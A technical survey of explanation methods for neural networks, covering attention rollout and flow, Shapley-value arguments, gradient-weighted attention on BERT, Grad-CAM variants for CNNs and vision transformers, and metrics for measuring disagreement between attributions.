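- **Attention multiplies two computed quantities**, the weights and the values. For a product $uv$, the usual rule assigns the full relevance to $u$ and again to $v$, which doubles the total. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient times input also fails to preserve the total in attention heads, so some heads can count for too much or too little.
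- **Skip connections add two quantities that may have opposite signs.** If a layer computes $10 + (-9) = 1$ and the output has relevance 1, the two inputs receive relevances of 10 and −9. The total is correct, but the individual scores can grow very large over several layers.

Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevances in proportion to their absolute sizes. The inputs in the second example then receive $10/19 \approx 0.53$ and $9/19 \approx 0.47$. This keeps the numbers stable, but it also gives a positive share to the input that lowered the output.

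For each block $b$ of the transformer, they multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \bigl( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \bigr)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and block 1 is nearest the output. The explanation is the row of $C$ for the classification token. Replacing $\nabla A \odot R$ with plain attention weights would give rollout, apart from a scaling factor.

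Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, most relevant first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is better, because accuracy should fall quickly when important pixels disappear. The area was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout, 24.0 for raw attention and 34.1 for a version of Grad-CAM adapted to the last attention layer. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, where a higher area is better, their method scored 54.2 and rollout 53.1. They call the improvement a large margin, which fits the lead over Grad-CAM better than the lead over rollout. Using only the last block gave 18.0 on the first test, so multiplying across layers contributed about one point. Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one lowered that area from 17.0 to 16.0, a gain unavailable to rollout because its map is the same for every class.

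A few months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) replaced the relevance scores with attention weights. For each head, the method takes the positive part of attention times gradient. Since attention is never negative, this equals Grad-SAM's product entry for entry, and the two methods differ only in how they combine the layers. The simpler version also works for cross-attention between text and images. It keeps a separate relevance matrix for each pairing of token types (text or image) and updates the matrices at every attention layer, so it can score image patches and words for the same prediction.

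### The game behind the attention-flow theorem

Shapley values come with guarantees that attention lacks. For example, a token that never changes the payoff always receives a score of zero. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) conclude that attention flow scores can be the Shapley values of some game, and so inherit these guarantees, but that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot.

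Attention flow can be treated as a cooperative game in which the players are the positions of one layer, such as the input tokens, and a group's payoff is the attention flow that passes through its members. The maximum flow is computed once, on the whole graph, so blocking one token removes that token's flow without changing the flow through the others. Each token therefore contributes the same amount whatever order the players join in, and that amount is its Shapley value.

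They argue against raw weights by taking the total attention as the payoff and assuming that the attention on an absent token moves to the others. Since each position's weights sum to one, every position that attends to others adds exactly 1 to the payoff when it joins. All such positions would have the same Shapley value, although they receive different amounts of attention.

The contrast between raw attention and attention flow depends on how the game treats absent tokens. Any numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the Shapley values of the game $v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$, because each player always adds its own number. Raw attention weights are therefore Shapley values if removing a token leaves the other weights fixed, which is how the proof for attention flow treats the flow, but not if the removed token's attention is redistributed.

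Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) dispute the proof itself in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along the network, so blocking one may free capacity for another. In the two-token example, token 1 can send 0.8 alone and token 2 can send 0.5 alone, but together they can send only 1.0. If we recompute the maximum flow for every group, token 1 adds 0.8 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.65, and token 2's is 0.35, neither of which equals the token's attention flow.

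Computing the flow only once avoids this conflict but makes the scores ambiguous. In the example, a maximum flow of 1.0 can give token 1 anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and the algorithm picks a value in that range arbitrarily. Rollout's split of 0.62 and 0.38 is one of these maximum flows. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. Each token's Shapley value then equals its flow by definition, 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other, and they call this correspondence "trivial". The payoff for both tokens together is 1.3, although the network can carry only 1.0 at once.

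None of these versions uses the model's output as the payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they think it reflects the model's confidence. For a single output position, such as the classification token, it cannot reflect confidence either. The weights in each row sum to one, so the joint maximum flow from that position is always 1, whether the model is certain or undecided.

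This limits what the guarantees mean. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted all the information the token holds about the label. But a zero score only shows that the token contributes nothing to the flow. SHAP values and attention flows can differ for the same sentence without either being wrong, because SHAP divides up a change in the model's output rather than the flow.

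### Gradient-weighted attention as a value function

Eggen and colleagues bring the output into the game by building the payoff from gradient-weighted attention. Let $M$ be the average of Grad-SAM's products over all layers and heads, with $M_{ij}$ the entry for position $i$ attending to position $j$. They propose three value functions, which they call characteristic functions:

- **Classification token:** $v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS}, i}$, where CLS is the classification token. The payoff is the sum of its entries for the tokens in the group.
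- **Mutual attention:** $v(S)$ is the sum of $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ over all pairs in $S$. A single token has the payoff $M_{ii}$.
- **Maximum mutual attention:** the same, but each pair contributes the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$.

The first version doesn't need the Shapley formula. Adding token $i$ to any group raises the payoff by $M_{\mathrm{CLS}, i}$, whichever tokens are already there. If $w(S)$ is the probability in the Shapley formula that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$, then

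$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w(S) \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr] = M_{\mathrm{CLS}, i} \sum_S w(S) = M_{\mathrm{CLS}, i},$$

because the probabilities sum to one. The result is the classification token's row of the gradient-weighted attention matrix. Eggen and colleagues note this collapse themselves. Any difference in performance between this version and Grad-SAM therefore comes from reading one row instead of adding up all of them.

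The mutual version also has a short formula. Each of two tokens completes their pair in half of all orders, so each receives half of the pair's payoff. With a small correction for the payoffs of single tokens, their derivation simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} (M_{ij} + M_{ji}) + \frac{1}{N} \Bigl( M_{ii} - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} M_{jj} \Bigr).$$

The formula also holds for the third version if the maximum of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ replaces $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$, because that maximum does not depend on which other tokens are present. Eggen and colleagues say instead that no such simplification exists, because the maximum is not linear. The simplification matters for their results because they computed the third version exactly only for short sentences and sampled 100 groups of tokens for each longer text. On IMDb, random sampling gave an F1 score of 0.569, no better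 than the 0.570 from a random ranking of the words. A better sampling scheme raised it to 0.804, so the low figure came from sampling error rather than a weakness of the score.

### Results on BERT

Eggen and colleagues tested the methods on three BERT models trained on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDb and AG News. The table gives the F1 score after keeping only the top 20 per cent of tokens, followed by comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls when the top tokens are masked. Higher is better for both.

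| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.630 / 0.070 | 0.570 / 0.039 | 0.746 / 0.020 |
| Attention, classification token | 0.735 / 0.134 | 0.752 / 0.133 | 0.897 / 0.087 |
| Attention, mutual | 0.667 / 0.098 | 0.779 / 0.106 | 0.827 / 0.051 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.804 / 0.152 | 0.782 / 0.115 | 0.895 / 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, classification token | 0.845 / 0.227 | 0.812 / 0.236 | 0.928 / 0.144 |
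| Gradient-weighted attention, mutual | 0.823 / 0.166 | 0.810 / 0.125 | 0.911 / 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.873 / 0.219 | 0.859 / 0.178 | 0.936 / 0.163 |

SHAP has the highest F1 score on all three datasets. On SST-2 sentences of at most 15 tokens, which were short enough to compute exact Shapley values of the model's output, the exact values scored 0.886 and 0.215, almost the same as SHAP's 0.886 and 0.216. Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token comes closest to SHAP, and pure attention is mostly weaker. Sufficiency measures how much of the prediction is lost when only the top tokens remain, so lower is better. SHAP and the classification-token version have similar sufficiency on SST-2 (0.149 and 0.153) but differ more on IMDb (0.179 and 0.208).

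The best merged score would therefore be the same without its Shapley calculation. In comprehensiveness, its lead over Grad-SAM is larger than Grad-SAM's lead over raw attention from the classification token on all three datasets. In F1, this is true only on AG News. For these classifiers, then, the choice of row in the attention matrix matters as well as the gradient. This is plausible because BERT predicts from the final state of the classification token.

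SHAP does clearly worse in one comparison, comprehensiveness on IMDb, where it scores 0.178 and the classification-token version scores 0.236. The test's design may explain part of the gap. Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by absolute score, so SHAP's top tokens can include words that count against the predicted class. Masking these words raises the prediction and lowers SHAP's result. Gradient-weighted attention has already discarded negative gradients, so its result cannot fall in the same way. Sampling error in the SHAP values of long reviews may also contribute to the gap.

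Two methods can perform similarly on tests yet select different words. For a news report about President Bush and the Middle East, SHAP and the classification-token version of the merged score each selected seven tokens but shared only *bush*, *east* and *allies*. SHAP also chose *freedom* and *democracy*, while the merged score chose *president*, *middle*, *thursday* and a full stop. For a negative review that began "complete lack of originality", they shared only one of three words, *lack*. Eggen and colleagues attribute such differences to their assumption that attention carries most of the information that matters for the output.

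### Computing costs

The main advantage of merged scores is speed. Rollout needs one forward pass and some matrix multiplications. Grad-SAM and all three versions by Eggen and colleagues need one forward and one backward pass, although the third version takes longer if the user samples groups of tokens instead of using the formula. The first method of Chefer and colleagues also propagates relevance back through every layer. By contrast, according to *AtMan*, SHAP and LIME need several hundred thousand forward passes, which is impractical for large language models.

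Attention flow is the exception among the merged scores because it is slow to compute. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation is proportional to $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. For a 12-layer BERT with 512 tokens, the ratio between the two expressions is about three million. These expressions give growth rates, not running times, but Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

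## Class activation maps as part of the network

The merged scores describe a prediction the model has already made, so changing them doesn't change the prediction. Some image networks instead use a heatmap to make the prediction.

### The Attention Branch Network

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, cut an ordinary convolutional network such as ResNet in two and add a side branch at the cut. An image passes through four steps:

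1. The feature extractor, which is the first part of the original network, turns the image into feature maps $g_1, \dots, g_C$.
2. The attention branch turns these into $K$ maps, one per class. As in CAM, it averages each class's map over the grid to get class probabilities of its own. A further convolution merges the $K$ maps into one, and a sigmoid function brings every value between 0 and 1. The result is the attention map $M$.
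3. The network multiplies every feature map by $M$, position by position. Fukui and colleagues tried two versions, $g'_c = M \cdot g_c$ and $g'_c = (1 + M) \cdot g_c$.
4. The perception branch, which is the rest of the original network, computes the final class probabilities from the $g'_c$.

CAM takes its weights from the last layer of a trained network, so it cannot produce a map during training. Fukui and colleagues replace that layer with a convolution, which makes a map available in every forward pass.

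The training loss is $L = L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{per}}$. $L_{\text{att}}$ compares the attention branch's class probabilities with the correct label, and $L_{\text{per}}$ does the same for the perception branch. $L_{\text{att}}$ also ties the $K$ maps to the classes.

Merging the $K$ maps makes $M$ the same for every class, like an attention weight and unlike a CAM. For a task with 40 facial attributes, Fukui and colleagues give the network a separate map for each attribute.

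The "1 +" in the second version is a residual term. It keeps a position where $M$ is 0 at full strength, instead of removing it from the features, and doubles a position where $M$ is 1. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 24.14 per cent. Plain multiplication lowered it to 23.28 and the residual version to 22.82. The residual version did better at four of the five network depths tested and became the default.

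The gains elsewhere were mostly modest by the standards of 2018. On ImageNet, the attention branch cut the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22.19 to 21.37 per cent. It also cut the error of VGG, an older network, from 26.24 to 25.55 per cent, whereas converting VGG to CAM raised it to 27.42. The gains were larger for recognising cars. With a 101-layer ResNet, accuracy rose from 90.2 to 97.1 per cent for the car's model and from 90.1 to 98.1 for its maker.

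These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the map. The attention branch also adds layers and a second loss, either of which could improve accuracy. Testing a version that keeps the branch and its loss but skips the multiplication would show how much the map contributes.

### Training the Grad-CAM map

Guided attention inference keeps the architecture and trains the Grad-CAM map instead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, wanted maps that cover whole objects, since ordinary training tends to produce maps of only the most distinctive parts. For each training image $I$, they compute the Grad-CAM map $A^c$ of a correct class $c$, turn it into a soft mask $T(A^c)$ with values close to 0 or 1, and erase the highlighted region:

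$$I^{*c} = I - T(A^c) \odot I.$$

The same network then scores the erased image. A high score for class $c$ means the map missed something the network can use, so Li and colleagues add this score to the classification loss. If a mask $H^c$ of the object is available, a further term, $(A^c - H^c)^2$, penalizes differences between the map and the mask. *Lesion-Specific Prediction with Discriminator-Based Supervised Guided Attention Module Enabled GANs* (2022) applies the same squared-error term to brain scans, using masks of multiple sclerosis lesions.

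After training, the network classifies images in the usual way. Grad-CAM can run only after the network has produced a class score, so its map is still a post-hoc explanation, even though such maps influenced the network's training.

Guidance can change what the network relies on. In the PASCAL VOC photographs that Li and colleagues used for training, boats usually appear with water. They collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and measured how often each network was right about whether there was a boat:

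| Training | Boat without water | Water without boat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| Erasing only | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| Erasing and 9 outlined boats | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Erasing and 78 outlined boats | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Erasing alone barely helped with boats out of water. Li and colleagues attribute this to erasing teaching the network to use everything associated with the class, including the water.

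Because such training teaches the network to produce maps that match an object's outline, a good match becomes weaker evidence that the network uses the object. Each cell of a late feature map also responds to a wide area of the image, so a cell on the boat can carry information about the water. The boat test avoids this problem by measuring predictions on pictures that separate the boat from the water.

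### Attention modules explained with Grad-CAM

Many image networks contain maps that multiply their features but that nobody shows to the user. The module that Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, add to every block of a network first weights the channels and then the positions. The spatial map is

$$M_s = \sigma\bigl(f^{7 \times 7}([\mathrm{avg}; \mathrm{max}])\bigr),$$

where avg and max are the average and the maximum over channels at each position, $f^{7 \times 7}$ is a convolution with a 7 by 7 filter and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With this module, the ImageNet error of ResNet-50 fell from 24.56 to 22.66 per cent.

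No separate loss ties these spatial maps to classes. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so one image produces 16 maps. To show which image regions the network relies on, Woo and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on its last convolutional layer. Judging by eye from example images, they found that the heatmaps covered the target objects better than those of a plain ResNet-50, and they conjectured that this focus explains the gain in accuracy. Because they compared heatmaps between two networks, their results don't show whether Grad-CAM agrees with the module's own spatial maps.

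*Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a small module added to a frozen classifier. The module produces a map that multiplies either the feature maps or the image, and it is trained so that the classifier still predicts the chosen class after this masking. The multiplication resembles that of the Attention Branch Network, but the map is post-hoc because the original classifier works without it.

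| Design | Map | Part of the original prediction? | What trains the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Branch Network | one CAM-like map | yes | class labels, at both branches |
| CBAM | one spatial map per block | yes | the final class loss |
| Guided attention inference | Grad-CAM | no | class labels, erasing and optional outlines |
| Learned map for a frozen classifier | CAM-like map | no | class loss of the masked classifier |

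### What a built-in map guarantees

Because $M$ is an input to the perception branch, a developer can replace it with another map and run that branch again. If the prediction changes, the map affected it. *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019) trains the network with maps edited by people, so that it learns to attend to the regions they would. One of its metrics, how closely the network's map matches the edited one, measures plausibility.

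Even if the map affects the output, its highest values need not mark the features that contribute most. Suppose a network of this kind sees a dog on grass, and the perception branch simply averages over positions and applies a linear layer. The table shows what each position adds to the score for "dog", leaving out the constant factor from averaging:

| | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map $M$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
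| Contribution before multiplication | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Contribution with $M \cdot g$ | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Contribution with $(1 + M) \cdot g$ | 0.95 | 2.20 |

Grad-CAM on the multiplied features would reproduce the contributions up to a constant factor. With plain multiplication, Grad-CAM and the built-in map both give the dog the most importance. With the residual term, Grad-CAM highlights the grass, because the built-in map can at most double a position's strength and the later layers give the grass far more weight. Both heatmaps are then correct, because $M$ shows which features the network amplified and Grad-CAM shows which features raised the score.

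A real perception branch has several more convolutional layers, which can combine positions or turn an amplified feature into evidence against the class. The two maps can also differ because Grad-CAM changes with the class while $M$ does not, and because developers often compute Grad-CAM at a later layer with a coarser grid. If they compute it on the features before the multiplication, changing a feature also changes $M$, so the gradient has a second path and they have to decide whether to hold $M$ fixed.

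Fukui and colleagues show their map next to CAM and Grad-CAM, but each heatmap comes from a separately trained network. In a picture of a terrier and a seat belt, their map highlights both objects, which they count as an advantage. However, Grad-CAM was explaining only the top class, so there was no reason to expect it to highlight both.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs feature maps with positions and channels. A convolutional network has them at every layer, but a vision transformer has lists of token vectors and attention matrices, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one must choose a substitute. An audit from August 2026 by Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examines 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close variant on such models. They identify several choices:

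- **The tensor.** Each layer offers six candidates: the normalised tokens before attention, the attention matrices, the outputs of the attention heads, the normalised tokens before the feed-forward network, the output of that network, and the output of the whole layer.
- **The weights.** One can average the gradients over all patch tokens or take the gradient at the classification token alone.
- **The target.** The gradient may be that of a class score, a probability after the softmax, or a score for how well an image matches a text.
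- **The grid.** One drops the classification token and arranges the remaining scores in the order of the patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 scores, which form a 14 by 14 grid. Software then enlarges the grid and usually rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so even a map of tiny values can appear in full contrast.

The base Vision Transformer has 12 layers, so six tensors per layer and two ways to compute the weights give 144 possible heatmaps for one class score. Wall and colleagues computed examples for a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where some maps were nearly blank because only the classification token goes on to the classifier. After the last attention step, changes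 to the patch tokens cannot affect the score, so their gradients are zero.

Few papers explain or justify their choices. Wall and colleagues sorted the 175 papers by the support they gave for using Grad-CAM on a transformer:

| Support for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only Grad-CAM or variants for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justifies its use or explicitly follows earlier work on transformers | 26 |
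| Cites such work without saying that it used the method | 18 |
| Cites only a software library | 17 |
| Cites nothing | 13 |

These categories measure omissions only indirectly, since a paper could cite just the original method and still name its layer and tensor. The best-described papers were the 13 of 26 that set out their own method, and even among these, five did not identify the exact tensor. The audit covers publicly available papers from a limited set of venues, and it did not test whether any of the heatmaps were faithful.

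### Two calculations called Grad-CAM

Six of the 13 methods work on token features and seven on attention. The token-feature methods mostly stay close to the original procedure, treating the dimensions of the token vectors as channels. For example, the segmentation method CLIP-ES averages the gradients over positions to get one weight per dimension, then adds up the weighted dimensions at each patch.

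Plug-and-Play VQA, a system that answers questions about images, belongs to the second group. It applies the Grad-SAM score, up to a constant factor, to a single layer, using the attention from text tokens to image patches and the gradient of a score for how well the image matches the text. It multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its own gradient and then sums the products, whereas the original Grad-CAM averages the gradients before multiplying.

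The name "Grad-CAM" seems to have spread partly through citation. Other papers in the audit most often followed the method from ALBEF, a 2021 model for images and text, doing so eight times. Ramprasaath Selvaraju, the first author of the original Grad-CAM paper, co-authored ALBEF. ALBEF applies "Grad-CAM" to attention in the last layer of the image encoder and the third layer of the encoder that combines image and text.

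Chefer and colleagues used the classification token's attention in the last layer as the feature map for Grad-CAM, because the gradients for all patch tokens are zero at that layer's output. Wall and colleagues point out that a comparison with such a baseline covers only one version of Grad-CAM. So the large lead that Chefer and colleagues reported over Grad-CAM on ImageNet may not hold against other versions.

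The two calculations can rank patches differently in the same model. For example, one attention head might give two patches the weights $\alpha = (0.8, 0.2)$. If the final layer computes a number $s_i$ from each patch $i$, with $s = (1, 3)$, the class score is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. For simplicity, this example assumes that the attention weights depend only on the patches' positions, and that $s_i = u^\top x_i$ for token features $x_i$ and fixed weights $u$.

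| "Grad-CAM" computed from | Formula | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token features | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar\alpha \, s_i)$, with $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| attention weights | $\alpha_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(s_i)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The gradient for dimension $k$ of patch $i$ is $\alpha_i u_k$. Averaging it over the patches replaces each patch's own attention weight with the mean, 0.5, so the first method ranks patch 2 highest. The second method keeps the individual weights and ranks patch 1 highest. In this simple model, its scores are the patches' exact contributions to the class score.

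A user who compares a transformer's attention map with its "Grad-CAM" map therefore needs to know how the "Grad-CAM" map was calculated. If the calculation multiplies attention weights by gradients, both maps depend on the same attention weights, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If it uses token features, a disagreement like the one in the example may come from the averaging step alone.

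## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

The last example had only two patches, so we could compare the heatmaps by checking whether they ranked the same patch first. When there are more features, two explanations can share their top features but rank them differently or give them opposite signs. Researchers have proposed several measures of disagreement, which can give very different results for the same pair of explanations.

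### Six metrics for lists of scores

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) define six metrics based on interviews with 25 data scientists. The metrics use only the order and signs of the scores, because the sizes of scores from different methods are not comparable. Four cover the top $k$ features, those with the largest absolute scores. The other two cover any set of features the user chooses, including the full set.

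Suppose a model uses five features from a patient's record:

| | Age | Blood pressure | Glucose | BMI | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| SHAP value | −0.05 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Rank by attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by absolute SHAP value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

With $k = 3$ for the first four metrics and all five features for the last two, the results are:

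| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | no meaning |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both lists contain at the same rank and with the same sign | no meaning |
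| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.8 |

Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n(n^2 - 1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. The differences here are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is $1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Of the ten pairs of features, only age with blood pressure and age with glucose change order.

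The sign metrics are meaningless here because attention has no sign. Software that treats every attention weight as positive would still report a sign agreement of 1/3, because blood pressure is the only one of the top three features with a positive SHAP value.

Moving age from first to third place is enough to produce results from 0 to 1. Both explanations would give a doctor the same three measurements to check, but they would disagree on which one is most important. Feature agreement also depends on $k$. It is 0 at $k = 1$, ½ at $k = 2$ and 1 at $k = 3$, and it always reaches 1 once $k$ covers all the features.

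Rank agreement is strict because moving one feature shifts the others too. Blood pressure and glucose each moved up one place when age dropped, so none of the three matches. Krishna and colleagues also tried a more lenient version, in which each shared feature counts as $1 - d/k$, where $d$ is the difference between its two ranks. This version gives 0.56 here.

Other papers use related measures on different scales. Kendall's $\tau$ is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so without ties an agreement of 0.8 becomes $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. *MCIR* (2026), which presents an attribution method, converts $\tau$ into a disagreement score, $(1 - \tau)/2$, or 0.2 in the example. For the top features, it uses the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. At $k = 2$, the lists share one of three distinct features, so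 the Jaccard index is 1/3, while feature agreement is 1/2.

### Disagreement in tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied their metrics to six post-hoc methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points around the input. Their four datasets were COMPAS (risk scores of criminal defendants, with seven features), German Credit (loan applicants, with twenty features), AG News and ImageNet. They increased the number of samples for each method until the attributions barely changed, so sampling error should account for little of the disagreement.

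On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. On both tables, most pairs of methods had several cases with a rank correlation near zero or below. Averages can hide these cases, where the two rankings are unrelated or tend to run in opposite orders.

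For AG News, they explained the predictions of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. These low scores exaggerate the disagreement, because one extra word at the top of a list pushes every other word down a place and can reduce rank agreement to zero. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words.

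Disagreement was greater for text than for tables, so Krishna and colleagues suggested that it may grow with the number of features. Their additional tests offer limited support for this. They saw no drastic change across four tables with 7 to 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table.

The image results differ most. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels (regions of a photograph) and had an average rank correlation of about 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was about 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend heavily on feature size. But the two comparisons also used different methods, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on COMPAS, which has only seven features. Summing these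 two methods' pixel scores within each superpixel and recomputing the correlation would separate the effect of feature size from that of the method.

### Attention compared with post-hoc scores

None of these six methods uses attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five post-hoc methods on five text datasets. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between attention rollout and the post-hoc methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. Even at 0.27, only about 63 per cent of word pairs were in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

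In DistilBERT, most of the post-hoc methods disagreed with one another as well as with attention. Even two approximations of SHAP had an average $\tau$ of only 0.04 to 0.18. In an LSTM trained on film-review sentences, $\tau$ ranged from 0.44 to 0.97 among the post-hoc methods, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 between attention and each of them. A low correlation with SHAP therefore sets attention apart from the other methods in the LSTM, but not in DistilBERT.

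Correlations can also be low because the methods rank unimportant words differently, since Kendall's $\tau$ gives the order of two filler words as much weight as the order of the two most important words. In one sentence, almost all the methods highlighted *technically*, yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reduces this problem. It calculates the fraction of features that two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these fractions, giving more weight to the shorter lists.

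### Overlap between heatmaps

The usual measure for heatmaps is intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index applied to areas. It requires a threshold to turn each heatmap into a region. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) sets the threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values, and cites earlier work that used one standard deviation above the mean. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) blurs the map, then keeps the same number of top-valued pixels as the object covers.

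The threshold can change the result completely. Take two heatmaps with six cells each:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Map B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

| Threshold | Region in A | Region in B | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1 | 2 | 0 |
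| Halfway between lowest and highest | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| Top two cells | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |

No single threshold suits every image either. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) compares class activation maps with outlines of brain tumours. The threshold that best fitted the outline ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile across images. Even with the best threshold for each image, the average intersection over union was only 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for Grad-CAM. The paper attributes the remaining mismatch mainly to the coarseness of the maps.

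Two maps that highlight the same place can have a low overlap score because their resolutions differ. If a network's last grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. Suppose a fine-grained method highlights a lesion of 100 pixels, and Grad-CAM highlights the one cell that contains it. The intersection over union of the two maps is at most 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

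The size of a highlighted region also depends on how the map is enlarged. If software copies each cell's value to all its pixels, a single bright cell surrounded by zeros gives a region of 1,024 pixels, whatever the threshold. With bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, the region has about 630 pixels above half the maximum and about 1,650 above a quarter. One can instead shrink the finer map to the coarse grid, but then positive and negative pixel scores within a cell may cancel out.

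### Agreement maps for malaria images

A single overlap score doesn't show where two heatmaps differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) separately maps where explanations agree and where they disagree, for networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells. It compares two coarse methods, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and two fine ones, integrated gradients and SHAP. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that map masks the image. The paper's version of SHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

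They first rescale both heatmaps, $S_A$ and $S_B$, to run from 0 to 1. The disagreement map marks the pixels where the difference $D = |S_A - S_B|$ is unusually large:

$$D(i,j) > \mu_D + k\,\sigma_D.$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of $D$ over the image, and $k$ now controls how strict the threshold is. The agreement map marks the pixels where each heatmap exceeds its own mean by more than $k$ times its own standard deviation. They set $k = 1$ and also show disagreement maps for $k = 0.5$, which marks more pixels, and $k = 2$, which marks fewer.

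Grad-CAM and Score-CAM disagreed over large connected regions whose location depended on the network. In EfficientNet-B0 they agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its outer boundary, while in ResNet-18 they disagreed mainly inside the parasite. For integrated gradients and SHAP, agreement and disagreement were scattered across the image like noise, which makes these maps hard to interpret. All four methods nevertheless did better than a random order in a test that revealed the image patch by patch, starting with the patches ranked most important.

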